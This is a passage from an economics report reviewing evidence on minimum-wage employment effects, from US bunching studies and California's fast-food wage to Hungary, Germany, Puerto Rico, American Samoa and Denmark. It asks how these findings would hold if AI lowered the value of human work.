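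Researchers had a similar exchange over comparisons between neighboring areas on either side of a state border. Neumark and two coauthors had found job losses with such comparisons. Dube and three coauthors replied in 2024 that the losses came from diverging trends in the 1990s, when minimum wage increases were rare and small, and that the same specifications showed no losses in data after 2000.

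### The 2026 challenge to the bunching results

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalyzed the data of Cengiz and colleagues. They used the newer approach, which gives each minimum wage increase its own window of years and its own comparison states, instead of the disputed older regressions. After changing several analytical choices, they found job losses.

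Their main objection is that Cengiz and colleagues measure jobs per resident. If a state has 1% fewer jobs and 1% fewer residents after raising its minimum wage, jobs per resident don't change. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez therefore divided jobs by a fixed population. They also added up jobs at every wage, arguing that minimum wages can force businesses to close, which eliminates better-paid jobs too. They reported results with each increase counted equally and results weighted by state population. The table gives changes as a percentage of total employment, with standard errors for the totals.

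| Part of the wage distribution | Jobs per current resident, weighted | Fixed population, weighted | Fixed population, each increase equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $4 below the new floor | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Up to $4 below (missing jobs) | −1.69 | −1.85 | −1.54 |
| From the floor to $5 above (excess jobs) | +1.66 | +1.61 | +1.19 |
| $5 or more above | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.84 |
| All jobs | −0.13 (0.39) | −0.61 (0.28) | −1.32 (0.38) |

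The left column reproduces Cengiz and colleagues' finding that missing and excess jobs balance out. The other two columns show significant job losses. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez merged minimum wage increases that came close together in the same state, most of the losses grew.

How far to accept this result depends on why population fell. Workers may have left because jobs disappeared, in which case jobs per resident understates the job losses. But people may also have been moving to cheaper states for other reasons, such as housing costs, and many of those states kept the federal minimum. In that case, holding population fixed attributes the effects of ordinary migration to the minimum wage. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found no difference in population trends before the increases, which supports their reading. But the population decline is clear only when small states count as much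 as large ones.

The largest loss in the table is also the hardest to attribute to minimum wages. It amounts to 1.32% of jobs, and 0.84 percentage points of that came from jobs paying at least $5 more than the new minimum. If the minimum wage caused the whole loss, it eliminated nearly twice as many of these jobs as lower-paid ones. Business closures could explain some of that, but firms that close because of a higher minimum wage presumably employ mostly people near the minimum. Losses this far above the minimum look more like the unrelated downturns that Cengiz and colleagues found in the older regressions.

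The results for restaurants are stronger. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found that restaurant employment fell by 0.9% to 1.2% even when measured per current resident, and by up to 2.0% on their other measures. The five-year average own-wage elasticities ranged from −0.57 to −1.44. Around the middle of that range, restaurant workers as a group would lose about as much from fewer jobs as they gain from higher pay.

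Dube and Lindner had found an elasticity of −0.03, with a standard error of 0.15, for restaurants in their own set of 60 minimum wage increases. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez gave each of those increases equal weight, the elasticity became −0.38 (0.16). When they kept the population weights but dropped California and New York, it was −0.43 (0.14). The finding of almost no job loss in restaurants thus depends heavily on those two large states.

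*Minimum wage effects and monopsony explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2023) follows those two states through 2019, when California's minimum wage reached $12 and the fast-food minimum was $15 in New York City and $12.75 in the rest of New York State. It finds substantial gains in earnings and no significant job losses, including with a version of the wage-bin method. Nobody seems to have shown why restaurants there would do better than those in smaller states. Excluding the two states makes sense if the reason is strong local economies, but it discards some of the best evidence if employers there simply adjusted well to higher minimum wages.

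Near-zero effects on low-wage jobs overall are still a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, but for restaurants a moderate job loss is now about as plausible as none.

### California's $20 fast-food wage

On April 1, 2024, California raised the minimum wage at fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. The law, AB 1228, covers chains with more than 60 locations nationwide, according to a Cato Institute brief, which calls the raise one of the largest one-time increases in American history. The new minimum was about 77% of the state's median wage, far above the range that Cengiz and colleagues studied. Although the minimum rose by 25%, average fast-food pay rose by only 7% or 8% relative to other states, probably because many workers already earned more than $16.

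Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) estimate in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* that fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country between September 2023, when the minimum wage law passed, and September 2024. The fall was 3.2% after adjusting for earlier trends. Their median estimate is a loss of 18,000 jobs.

*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) uses the same payroll census, with data through the third quarter of 2025. A conventional comparison gives an own-wage elasticity of −0.19. Weighting the comparison states so that together they match California's path before the law shrinks the elasticity to −0.04. Estimates from a second federal dataset, which also tracks hires and departures, are more positive. Across all 32 versions of the analysis, the estimates range from −0.29 to +0.26.

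Dube also found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the increase, which might explain part of the measured job loss. The payroll census counts everyone paid during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, according to *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of his paper by the research library Altiorem. If a cook quits in the middle of that period and a replacement starts, the census counts both. When fewer people quit, the count falls even if the restaurant always has the same number of cooks.

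The share of workers leaving each quarter fell by about 3 to 6 percentage points. If pay periods last two weeks and restaurants replace each worker who leaves, this distortion would lower the count by roughly 0.5% to 0.9%, which is too little to account for a 3% decline.

*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) revises the earlier paper by Clemens and colleagues to cover a longer period. It reports that after one year, employment had declined 3% in the payroll census but only 1.5% in the second dataset. After two years, the decline was about 3.5% in both. Dube's data from the second dataset ended in 2024, nine months after the law took effect, so the two teams' results may differ partly because job losses came late. The agreement between the datasets after two years also makes it harder to attribute the decline to how the payroll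 census counts people.

A third team, led by Michael Reich at the University of California, Berkeley, avoided the government datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that Reich used payroll data from the payments company Square, job postings from Glassdoor, phone-location data on how many workers were in a restaurant, and menu prices from DoorDash. He found that weekly pay for covered workers rose by 11%, employment did not fall and prices rose by about 1.5%. In a draft paper, Pandit of Northeastern University instead finds meaningful cuts in hours and staffing per shift, but no immediate large-scale job loss. If employers cut hours, counting workers would understate the fall in the work they buy.

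The teams also disagree about prices. In *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (2026), Clemens and coauthors found that restaurant prices rose 3.3% to 3.6% in four California metropolitan areas relative to 17 areas elsewhere. Grocery prices showed no such difference. In Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), Alex Tabarrok argues that the price and job estimates support each other because they are consistent and were made independently, though largely by the same economists. If customers buy 1% less for each 1% rise in price, sales would fall by about 3.5%, close to the estimated fall in employment.

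The price and job figures match less closely than they seem to. The price index covers all restaurant meals, while the job figure covers only fast food. If labor is 30% of a restaurant's costs, an 8% raise increases its costs by 2.4%, so passing on the whole cost of the raise would lift prices by less than 3.5%, even at the chains that the law covers. Clemens and coauthors attribute part of the price increase to spillovers, and some of it may be unrelated to the law.

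A 3.2% fall in jobs after an 8% raise is an own-wage elasticity of −0.4, on the border between small and medium in Dube and Zipperer's classification. The disagreement is therefore between an effect near zero and a moderate one. Even by Clemens and colleagues' estimates, total fast-food pay in California rose by about 4%, though that does little for people who lost work or couldn't find it. The rise is consistent with the argument in The Sling's *Was California's 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?* that a slight fall in employment need not mean workers lost overall.

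California's ratio of 77% is about what a $15 federal minimum wage would reach if the US median wage fell by 27%. The comparison is only partial, because California's law raised the minimum wage in one industry, where customers still wanted the work, and workers who could not get a fast-food job could look for others at $16. If the value of work fell generally, employers could not afford the same wages in any industry, and workers would have few better jobs to move to.

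### What AI would do to the method

The bunching estimator assumes that pay at every level would have moved in parallel in the raising and comparison states if neither had changed its floor. Researchers can check this for the years before an increase, and can also check whether employment changed far above the floor, where the floor should have no effect. Cengiz and colleagues found almost no change in either case. But these checks worked in decades when no single shock moved a large share of middle-income jobs toward the minimum wage.

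AI could bias the estimate in the invented example. Suppose that, in the years after the increase, AI reduces the value of 10,000 jobs in the raising state from $20 an hour to $16 and has no effect in the comparison state. These jobs land in the bins just above the floor, raising the count of excess jobs from 59,000 to 69,000. The floor eliminated 1,000 jobs, but it now appears to have created 9,000. If AI instead affects only the comparison state, the count of excess jobs falls to 49,000, and the floor appears to have eliminated 11,000 jobs. An analyst could see from the higher bins that 10,000 jobs had moved, but could not tell from the bins alone how many of the jobs near the floor had come from there.

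Such differences between states are likely because states with high wages tend to have higher minimum wages and more of the office work that AI can do. The bias could go in either direction, depending on whether AI mostly pushes office workers into low-paid jobs or reduces their spending at restaurants and shops.

A large enough fall in wages would also invalidate the assumption that minimum wages barely affect better-paid jobs, so jobs well above the minimum would no longer be a neutral reference point. In their working paper, Cengiz and colleagues calculate the effect of low-paid workers' wages on the number of better-paid jobs as s(σ − η). Here s is the share of production that comes from minimum-wage workers, σ measures how readily employers swap low-paid workers for better-paid ones, and η measures how strongly customers respond to prices. With s at 2%, σ at 1.4 and η at 1, the result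 is 0.008, so a 10% raise for low-paid workers adds less than 0.1% to the number of better-paid jobs. If wages fell so far that minimum-wage workers accounted for 30% of production, the same raise would add 1.2%.

The estimator also works only when a minimum wage rises. In the partial fall, the value of the example worker's hour drops but no law changes, so there is no event around which to compare states. Even with an increase, the five-year window may be too long. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, so a single window would mix years of normal wages with years in which employers would pay very little.

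Researchers could instead treat the arrival of a capable AI system as the event, and compare changes in pay and employment in the same occupation between states with a $7.25 floor and states with floors of $15 or more. If the floor matters, pay should fall further in the low-floor states and employment should fall further in the high-floor ones. The comparison would be convincing only if the occupation's pay and employment had followed similar trends in both groups of states beforehand, and if employers in both adopted AI at about the same speed.

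## Why do minimum wages usually cost few jobs, and would the reasons hold?

When a $15 floor lifts the example worker's pay from $14, someone has to pay the extra dollar. American employers facing floors of up to about 59% of the median wage mostly seem to have covered such raises without cutting many jobs, and economists disagree about how. An employer may have been paying so little that it can absorb the cost, or it may raise its prices. Zipperer, in *Turnover, Prices, and Reallocation*, also points to lower staff turnover and to low-wage workers moving to better-paying employers. A fall in the value of work would affect these explanations differently.

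### Employers that pay less than the work is worth

The example worker's employer pays $14 for an hour worth $20, so it has room to pay more. If such gaps explain why minimum wages cost few jobs, they should cost the fewest where employers have the most power over pay. Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration*, tested this with job advertisements from some 40,000 American websites. For each occupation and county, they measured how concentrated hiring was, using an index that is 1 if a single employer posts all the vacancies and 0.25 if four employers post equal numbers. They then measured how employment in general merchandise stores, such as Walmart and Target, changed when minimum wages rose.

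In the least concentrated third of markets, a 10% higher minimum wage reduced employment by about 2%. It had almost no effect in the middle third and raised employment by about 3.5% in the most concentrated third. Azar and colleagues found the same pattern in fast food and, using the bunching method, among low-wage jobs overall. Concentrated markets tend to be rural and less productive, which might have explained the pattern, but it remained when they let the effect of the minimum wage vary with population density and average earnings. Martin Popp of Germany's Institute for Employment Research also finds that minimum wages raise employment in highly concentrated markets. An average effect close to zero can therefore include job losses in some places and gains in others.

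Azar and colleagues note that their prediction holds only if the minimum wage is not too high relative to productivity. Suppose the value of the example worker's hour falls and, without a minimum wage, the employer would still pay 70% of that value.

| Case | Value of an hour's work | Wage without a floor | Largest raise a floor can give without ending the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $20.00 | $14.00 | $6.00 |
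| Partial fall | $12.00 | $8.40 | $3.60 |
| Deep fall | $4.00 | $2.80 | $1.20 |
| Near-zero case | $0.50 | $0.35 | $0.15 |

After a partial fall in the market value of her work, a $10 floor would still raise her pay and keep her job, but a $15 floor would end it. The last two rows assume she would work for less than her $8 reservation wage, which she would not do.

AI could give employers more power over the wages of the workers they keep. If half the employers in a town replace their staff with AI, the other half face less competition for workers. In the model used by Azar and colleagues, going from four equal employers to two doubles the concentration index. The example worker might then get less than 70% of her $12, and a well-chosen minimum wage would help her more, but it still could not exceed $12.

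Choosing the floor well is difficult even without AI, because employers differ. Suppose a second employer gets only $14.50 from an hour of the same work. A $15 floor ends the jobs there while leaving the first employer with a gap of $5. In *Minimum Wages, Efficiency and Welfare*, Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2025) model how much these differences matter in the American economy. As the floor rises, each firm passes through three stages. At first the floor is below what the firm pays and does not constrain it. Then the floor raises pay, and the firm employs everyone who wants to work there at that wage. Finally the floor is so high that the firm turns people away. The least productive firms reach the last stage first.

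As a result, the floor does little to correct employers' power over pay. In a model where all workers have the same skills, the floor that corrects it best is $7.60, and the gain is worth 0.2% of lifetime consumption. Ending employers' power would be worth 6.3%. The large firms with the widest gaps between pay and the value of workers' output mostly pay above such a floor already, and they raise wages little when smaller rivals have to. The best floor rises to $11 once the model includes workers of different skills and counts the benefit of moving income from business owners to low-paid workers. The $11 floor makes the economy slightly less efficient, so its whole net gain comes from that transfer.

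Berger and colleagues leave out automation and higher consumer prices, and they expect that including either would reduce the efficiency gains further. If they are right, minimum wages mainly redistribute what human work earns, so they can do little when that work earns little. If an hour of work is worth 50 cents to the employer, the highest minimum wage that keeps the job is worth 15 cents to the worker.

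Savings from lower turnover depend on workers having other jobs to go to. A higher minimum wage saves an employer money if people who would have quit decide to stay, as many did in California's fast-food restaurants. If many displaced workers are competing for every vacancy, few people quit and replacements are easy to find, so raising the minimum wage saves almost nothing.

### Customers who pay more and owners who earn less

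In April 2000 the Hungarian government unexpectedly announced that it would raise the monthly minimum wage from 25,500 forints to 40,000 in January 2001, and promised 50,000 for 2002. The minimum wage rose from about 35% of the median wage to 55% in two years. Harasztosi and Lindner (2019), in *Who Pays for the Minimum Wage?*, used the tax records of about 19,500 firms to compare firms where many workers had earned less than the new minimum with firms where few had.

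Four years after the reform, firms where everyone had earned less than the new minimum had raised average wages by 54% more than firms with no such workers. Their employment was 10% lower, so about one low-wage worker in ten lost a job. The own-wage elasticity was −0.18 (standard error 0.03), close to the median American estimate even though the minimum wage increase was far larger.

Because the tax records include revenue, costs and profits, Harasztosi and Lindner could also work out who paid for the reform. By 2002 it had added labor costs equal to 3.8% of the exposed firms' original revenue. Customers covered 2.8 percentage points of this, or about 75%, through higher spending, after subtracting what the firms paid for materials and other items. Owners covered the other 1.0 point, or about 25%, which was not trivial because the average firm's profit was 3.2% of revenue. Rich and poor households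 spent a similar share of their budgets on things that minimum-wage workers produced, so the higher prices fell on both about equally.

Hungarian shops and restaurants could raise prices together without losing many customers because they all had to pay the same minimum wage. Exporters had less room to raise prices because they competed with foreign firms that did not have to pay it. For each 1% increase in labor costs, exporters cut employment by 0.84%, while the cut in local industries was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

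Harasztosi and Lindner estimate that a 1% price increase reduced sales by about 0.1% at the average firm and about 3.6% at an exporter. If a firm spends 18% of its revenue on labor and its labor costs rise by 10%, it has to raise prices by about 1.8% to cover the increase. It then loses 0.2% of its sales if it is an average firm and 6.6% if it is an exporter.

They doubt that employers' wage-setting power explains their results. If it did, firms with a moderate share of low-paid workers should have cut no jobs, and only firms with a large share should have cut any, but job losses rose in a straight line with that share. Manufacturers also raised prices and sold less, whereas employers with wage-setting power should respond to a moderate minimum wage by hiring more people, producing more and charging less. But a 54% raise may have been too large for this test. In the example, it would take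 the wage from $14 to $21.56, which is more than the work is worth, so the job would be lost however much wage-setting power the employer had. The Hungarian results are good evidence about very large increases, but weaker evidence against the findings of Azar and colleagues about smaller ones.

A firm that sells an AI-run version of the same service is like Hungary's foreign rivals, because it employs nobody to do the work and so the minimum wage adds nothing to its costs. In the partial fall, that firm charges $12 for what the example worker produces in an hour. Her employer would have to charge 25% more to cover a $15 wage, even if it had no other costs. If customers responded like the buyers of Hungarian exports, her employer would lose more than half its sales. If they saw no difference between the two services, it would lose all its sales.

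Lower profits would not cover the gap either. A company that uses AI may easily be able to afford $15 an hour, but it would still lose $3 on every hour it employed her. Hungarian owners accepted lower profits, but on workers who still brought in more than they cost.

The prospects are better if AI cannot do the work and the work's value has fallen only because people displaced from other jobs now compete for it. Suppose office workers retrain as hairdressers until a haircut that takes an hour sells for $12. A $15 minimum wage applies to every salon with employees, so they can all raise their prices to $15 together. If their customers responded as little to prices as those of the average Hungarian firm did, the salons would lose only 2% or 3% of their business after this 25% increase. The value of the hour would rise back to $15, and most hairdressers who already had jobs would keep them.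 But the minimum wage would shut out many of the displaced office workers, and self-employed hairdressers could undercut the salons because no minimum wage applies to them.

The price would have to rise from $4 to $15 in the deep-fall case, and from 50 cents to $15 in the near-zero case. The Hungarian estimates don't cover increases that large. Many customers' own pay would also have collapsed.

### Moves to better employers

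Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, €8.50 an hour, in January 2015. About 15% of workers had been earning less, and two early studies had predicted up to 900,000 job losses. Dustmann, Lindner and colleagues (2021) followed individual workers through official records in *Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wage*.

Low-paid workers normally get faster raises than others and are also more likely to stop working, even without a minimum wage. Dustmann and colleagues therefore compared changes in workers' pay and employment from 2014 to 2016 with the changes for workers at the same pay level from 2011 to 2013. They then subtracted the corresponding difference for workers who earned more than €12.50 an hour, whom the minimum wage should not have affected. Among workers who had earned less than €8.50 an hour, hourly pay rose by an extra 5.4% and daily pay by an extra 9.3%. Their chance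 of still having a job two years later did not fall and may have risen by almost a percentage point.

Some of these workers had moved to better employers. They did not change jobs more often than before, but those who moved went to workplaces that were larger, lost fewer staff and offered more full-time work. On average, the reform moved low-paid workers to employers whose daily pay was 1.8% higher, which accounts for 14% to 17% of the gain in daily pay. For hourly pay, the share was only about 5%, because most of the improvement in employers came from longer hours and more skilled workplaces, not from higher pay for the same kind of worker. Commutes also became longer, which offset part of the gain. Businesses with fewer than three employees were more likely to close in the areas that the minimum wage affected most.

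Dustmann and colleagues could not observe hours after 2014, so they estimated hourly pay from daily pay. They cite two other studies in which working hours fell by about 3% after the reform, although neither could clearly separate the fall from chance or earlier trends. They also cite Bossler and Gerner, who found slightly lower employment at the most exposed workplaces. Dustmann and colleagues think part of that loss was workers moving to other workplaces, which a comparison of workplaces would count as lost jobs.

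The reform came at a good time, with unemployment falling from 7.1% in 2011 to 6.1% in 2016 and employers hiring. The minimum wage was also only 48% of the median wage. Dustmann warned in a press release from his university, UCL, "Our findings do not necessarily generalise to other labour markets".

Moving to a better employer can keep the example worker in work only if one will pay at least the $15 minimum for an hour of her labor. That is quite possible if the value of work falls only in some firms or occupations, but if it falls everywhere, she will have no such employer to move to.

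AI may also weaken the link between a firm's productivity and its need for workers. Dustmann and colleagues found that workers in Germany moved to firms with higher predicted revenue per worker, and those firms were hiring. A company that runs almost entirely on AI could have very high revenue per worker and still gain nothing from employing one more person. The firms that grow after a minimum wage forces weaker competitors to close might then be the ones that hire least.

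### Better applicants and fewer hours

Employers can also respond to a minimum wage by hiring different people. Horton (2025), in *Price floors and employer preferences*, tested this by randomly imposing minimum wages in an online labor market. People anywhere in the world could bid for jobs such as programming, data entry and transcription, most of which lasted a week or two. According to *RCTs and the minimum wage* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Horton assigned floors of $0, $2, $3 or $4 an hour to 160,000 job postings. Workers could not bid below a posting's floor. Because chance decided which employers faced a floor, the comparison avoids the differences between states that complicate American studies.

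In Horton's experiment, employers who faced a wage floor paid substantially higher wages. Somewhat fewer of them hired anyone, and hours worked fell much more than hires did. They also chose more productive workers, who finished projects sooner, which partly explains the fall in hours. After the experiment, the platform imposed a minimum on the whole market. Horton found that employers still shifted toward more productive workers, which disadvantaged less productive ones, and that they posted far fewer of the affected jobs.

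This seems to conflict with the finding of Cengiz and colleagues that American employers did not replace less-qualified workers after states raised their minimum wages. Both can be true, since that study compared groups defined mostly by age and education, and an employer can pick a faster 19-year-old over a slower one without changing how many teenagers it employs. Online employers also have an unusually wide choice of applicants. Horton's results are probably a better guide to work that people can do from anywhere, which is also the work most exposed to AI.

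AI may eventually make hiring decisions too. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) had language models act as an employer choosing a dishwasher from applicants with different experience and wage demands. When they added a minimum wage, the models on average shifted toward more experienced applicants, as human employers had. Horton and colleagues stress that such simulations need to be checked against how real people behave.

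In a partial fall, employers can save some jobs by hiring more productive workers, though not for the same people. Suppose the example worker would take 40 hours to finish a project worth $480, so her work is worth $12 an hour. Someone 25% more productive could finish it in 32 hours, which also costs $480 at the $15 minimum wage. The employer can then get the project done legally, but the example worker loses her job and there are eight fewer hours of paid work. In a deep fall, the replacement would have to be 3.75 times as productive as she is, which a few exceptional people might be. In the near-zero case, the replacement would have to be 30 times as productive.

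Counting jobs would miss much of this, because the number of people employed could stay the same while hours fell and different workers held the jobs. Both changes matter more as the minimum wage rises relative to the value of work.

### When the median falls and the floor does not

A legal minimum wage usually stays the same until someone changes it. The $15 floor is now 56% of the US median wage of about $26.55. The table shows what happens if all wages fall by the same proportion as the value of the example worker's hour, first with the floor fixed at $15 and then with the law keeping it at 56% of the median.

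| Case | Median wage | $15 floor as a share of the median | Floor fixed at 56% of the median | Value of the hour minus that floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $26.55 | 56% | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| 10% fall | $23.90 | 63% | $13.50 | $4.50 |
| Partial fall (40%) | $15.93 | 94% | $9.00 | $3.00 |
| Deep fall (80%) | $5.31 | 282% | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Near-zero case (97.5%) | $0.66 | 2,260% | $0.38 | $0.12 |

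If the median wage fell by little more than 4%, an unchanged $15 floor would exceed 59% of it, the highest ratio in the American study by Cengiz and colleagues. A 10% fall would take the floor past France's current ratio. The Hungarian and German floors, at 55% and 48% of the median, were both lower relative to wages than the $15 floor is today. So the evidence that floors cause few job losses would stop applying quite early in a general fall in wages, well before the 25% fall that would bring the value of the example worker's hour down to $15 and the ratio up to 75%.

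### Tying the floor to the median

Some governments already set targets for the minimum wage as a share of median earnings. In 2019 Sajid Javid, then the British chancellor, said he wanted to raise it to two-thirds of the median within five years, according to Dustmann and colleagues. Politicians have used such targets to raise minimum wages, but a law could also let the minimum wage fall with the median.

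If the value of work falls generally, indexing the minimum wage to the going wage keeps it below the value of work. After the partial fall, the indexed minimum is $9, the employer still makes $3 an hour, and the worker earns slightly more than the $8.40 she would get without a minimum. Azar and colleagues assume this kind of minimum in their model, setting it at the same percentage of the going wage in every market.

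Indexing keeps the job legal but gives up most of the worker's protection. After the deep fall, the law would allow a job at $3 an hour, and the example worker would turn it down because her reservation wage is $8. If she had no other income and had to accept, she would be very poor unless AI had also made most of what she buys far cheaper. An indexed floor limits how much of the value of work an employer can keep, but it does not guarantee that the worker's share is enough to live on.

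A minimum wage indexed to the median wage would also lag behind a rapid decline, because governments measure the median after the fact. If wages fell by 30% in a year and the law used the previous year's median, a minimum meant to be 56% of the median would be about 80% of the current median.

The median wage can mislead because it includes only people who have jobs. If five workers earn $8, $12, $16, $20 and $24 an hour, their median wage is $16, and a minimum wage set at 56% of the median is about $9. If the $8 worker loses her job as a result, the median of the remaining four is $18, and the next adjustment raises the minimum to about $10. A government could avoid this by using the median of a fixed earlier group of workers and estimating what those without jobs would now earn, but that is much harder than taking the median from a survey.

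The most serious difficulty arises when the value of work falls unevenly. If the value of the example worker's hour drops by 40% but the national median drops by only 5%, the indexed floor is $14.25, and her $12 job is still illegal. Separate floors for each occupation or region would follow the value of her work more closely, but they would also be lowest for the workers AI had hurt most. Legislators would have to decide which occupations had lost value because of AI and where employers were simply using their power to pay less.

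## What happened where a wage floor stood far above what workers could produce?

A few places and groups have had wage floors that were very high relative to local pay or output, as the $15 floor would be if the value of the example worker's hour fell to $12 or $4. In most of these cases a government or a union raised the floor, whereas AI would lower the value of work while the floor stayed the same. These cases are still better guides to that situation than the average American estimates, which come from more moderate floors.

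### Islands under the mainland's minimum

Congress has applied the US federal minimum wage to Puerto Rico twice. In 1938 the federal minimum was 25 cents an hour, perhaps double the island's average wage. Many employers ignored it and others threatened to close, so in 1940 Congress let committees set lower floors for each industry (Krueger 1994, *The Effect of the Minimum Wage When It Really Bites*). The second attempt lasted, with laws passed in 1974 and 1977 raising the industry floors to the mainland level by 1983.

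*When the Minimum Wage Really Bites* (Castillo-Freeman and Freeman, 1992) studied Puerto Rico, where the average minimum wage from 1974 to 1987 was between 63% and 75% of average manufacturing pay, compared with 34% to 45% on the US mainland. In 1983 a quarter of the island's workers earned within five cents of the $3.35 minimum.

Using yearly data from 1951 to 1987, they estimated that a floor 10% higher relative to average pay reduced the share of the population with jobs by 1.0% to 1.5%. This effect was modest, but Puerto Rico's floor was nearly twice as high relative to pay as the mainland's. They concluded that the island had 8% to 10% fewer jobs than it would have had if its floor had been the same relative to pay as the mainland's. In an earlier version, *Minimum Wages in Puerto Rico* (1991), they attributed the loss to the height of the floor, not to employers being unusually sensitive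 to it.

Employment grew by 1% over the decade after 1973 in industries that already had the federal minimum wage that year, but employment fell by 32% in industries where the minimum had been more than 10 cents below the federal level.

Krueger reanalyzed the same data and found the evidence "surprisingly fragile". The result from the yearly figures depends heavily on 1974 and 1975, when the floor rose and employment dropped, but oil prices had also just jumped and the mainland was in recession. A similar rise in the floor in 1966 and 1967 had no visible effect on employment.

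The industry comparison has a different weakness. Of the 42 industries in the data, 37 were in manufacturing, which employed only a fifth of the island's workers in 1980, and a tiny industry counted as much as a large one. When Krueger weighted the industries by size, the estimated elasticity went from −0.54 to +0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. He also found that employment in textiles, clothing, leather and footwear fell by 25% in Puerto Rico and 22% on the mainland between 1973 and 1984, so the wage floor probably explains only a small part of Puerto Rico's decline.

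Dube and Zipperer wrote in Equitable Growth's *Puerto Rico's predicaments* that clear evidence of job losses "remains elusive", but Krueger expected a very high wage floor to eliminate jobs. Plausible losses range from almost none to about a tenth of all jobs, which is surprisingly little for such a high floor.

Part of the explanation may be that employers had room to adjust. Krueger retells a study by Lloyd Reynolds and Peter Gregory of Puerto Rico's bra factories, where the minimum wage roughly quadrupled between 1950 and 1961. The number of production workers rose from 730 to 7,210 in the ten years to 1961. Output per worker more than tripled, largely through better management and closer supervision, while profits fell from 22% of sales in 1953 to 11% in 1961. These factories had been paying far less than the work was worth, or could soon be worth, which left room for wages to rise. AI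 would remove that room by lowering the value of the work.

People could also leave for the mainland. In 1980 a third of people aged 20 to 64 who were born in Puerto Rico lived there. Castillo-Freeman and Freeman found that only 38% of the men who emigrated around 1983 had been employed in the three months before, compared with 55% of male residents of similar ages. They could not show that the floor increased the number of migrants, but they argue that migration made a mainland-level floor workable, because many people without jobs moved to where there were jobs. Their estimate of job losses may be too low, because it counts only people still on the island.

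In American Samoa, a US territory in the South Pacific, two tuna canneries employed about a third of workers. In 2007 Congress ordered the territory's minimum wages to rise by 50 cents a year until they reached the federal level. The cannery minimum was then $3.26 an hour and the median cannery worker earned $3.30, so the minimum was already 99% of the median. The minimum had risen to $4.76 by May 2009. That September one cannery closed, eliminating more than 2,000 jobs.

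In *American Samoa and Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress, calculated a cannery's incentive to leave American Samoa. A cannery that stayed would pay 2,000 people $4.76 an hour. If it moved the cleaning and cutting of the fish abroad and the canning to the US mainland, it could pay 1,700 people about 75 cents an hour and another 300 people $7.25. The move would save about $12 million a year in wages and add about $320,000 in tariffs. At the old minimum of $3.26, it would have saved about $6 million in wages, so the higher floor roughly doubled an existing incentive to leave.

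In American Samoa, the number of hourly cannery workers fell by 58% between 2007 and 2013, and total employment fell by 11% between 2007 and 2012, according to GAO's *American Samoa and The Commonwealth of The Northern Mariana Islands* (2014). GAO could not separate the effect of the minimum wage from the effects of the global recession, energy prices and freer trade. A tsunami also struck the territory in the same month that a cannery closed.

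In 2010 cannery officials told GAO that the wage increases had contributed significantly to the closure, but in GAO's *American Samoa* (2020) the former owner called them a minor factor, less important than tuna supply, labor availability and utility costs. The remaining cannery had said it was not viable at a minimum wage of $4.76, but it was still operating in 2020 at $5.56. Employers who want a lower floor have a reason to exaggerate its effects, so their forecasts are weak evidence. The 2020 report also shows that total employment in 2018 was back at its 2007 level of about 17,000, although the canning industry had shrunk by 45%.

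A simple before-and-after comparison is misleading for the Northern Mariana Islands, another Pacific territory. Congress raised the minimum wage there under the same law, and employment fell by 27% between 2006 and 2008. Most of that decline came from garment factories, which could no longer compete once the US had lifted its quotas on foreign clothing.

### A higher minimum at eighteen

In Denmark, legal minimum pay jumps when a worker turns 18. This is a much cleaner test, because a cashier is no more productive the day after a birthday than the day before. In *Do Lower Minimum Wages for Young Workers Raise Their Employment?*, Kreiner, Reck and Skov used monthly payroll records for the whole Danish population. At 18, hourly pay rises by 40%, employment falls by 33% and total hours fall by 45%, so the group's total earnings barely change.

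These percentages are consistent if each is a share of the midpoint between the old and new values. On that basis, a rise in pay from $8 to $12 is 40% and a fall in hours from 122.5 to 77.5 is 45%, so total pay falls from $980 to $930. Dividing the fall in employment by the rise in pay gives an own-wage elasticity of about −0.8, or −1.1 using hours. Kreiner and colleagues think an elasticity between −0.6 and −1.1 is right for predicting the effect of changing the youth minimum. Even −0.6 is more than four times the median American estimate.

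Losing the job also seemed to have lasting effects. According to a research brief for the Cato Institute, people who lost their jobs at 18 were about 15 percentage points less likely to be working two years later than those who kept them. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups that existed before they turned 18.

The Danish result may not apply elsewhere, mainly because Danish employers have an unusually good alternative to 18-year-olds. A shop can replace an 18-year-old with a 17-year-old who does the same work at a lower minimum wage. Some of the jobs lost at 18 therefore go to younger teenagers, so a minimum wage that rose for workers of all ages would probably eliminate fewer jobs in total.

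But this makes Denmark a better precedent for AI. The example worker's employer would also have a cheaper alternative that the minimum wage does not cover, in this case AI, and the jobs AI took would not go to other people. The Samoan canneries had a similar alternative in workers abroad.

### Floors that rose as demand fell

East Germany is the largest case of wages rising above what workers could produce, although collective agreements rather than a legal minimum set the floor. In July 1990 the country adopted the West German mark, and employers converted wages one for one. Unions and employers' associations then agreed to raise pay toward western levels, and in the metal industry they planned to reach western basic rates by 1994.

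In 1991, pay in eastern Germany averaged a little under half the western level, while output per worker was about a third of it, so wages per unit of output were around 40% higher than in the west. Roughly a third of East German jobs disappeared between 1989 and 1993, and more than a million people moved west. George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and two colleagues argued in 1991 that very few of the old industrial enterprises could cover even their day-to-day costs from sales.

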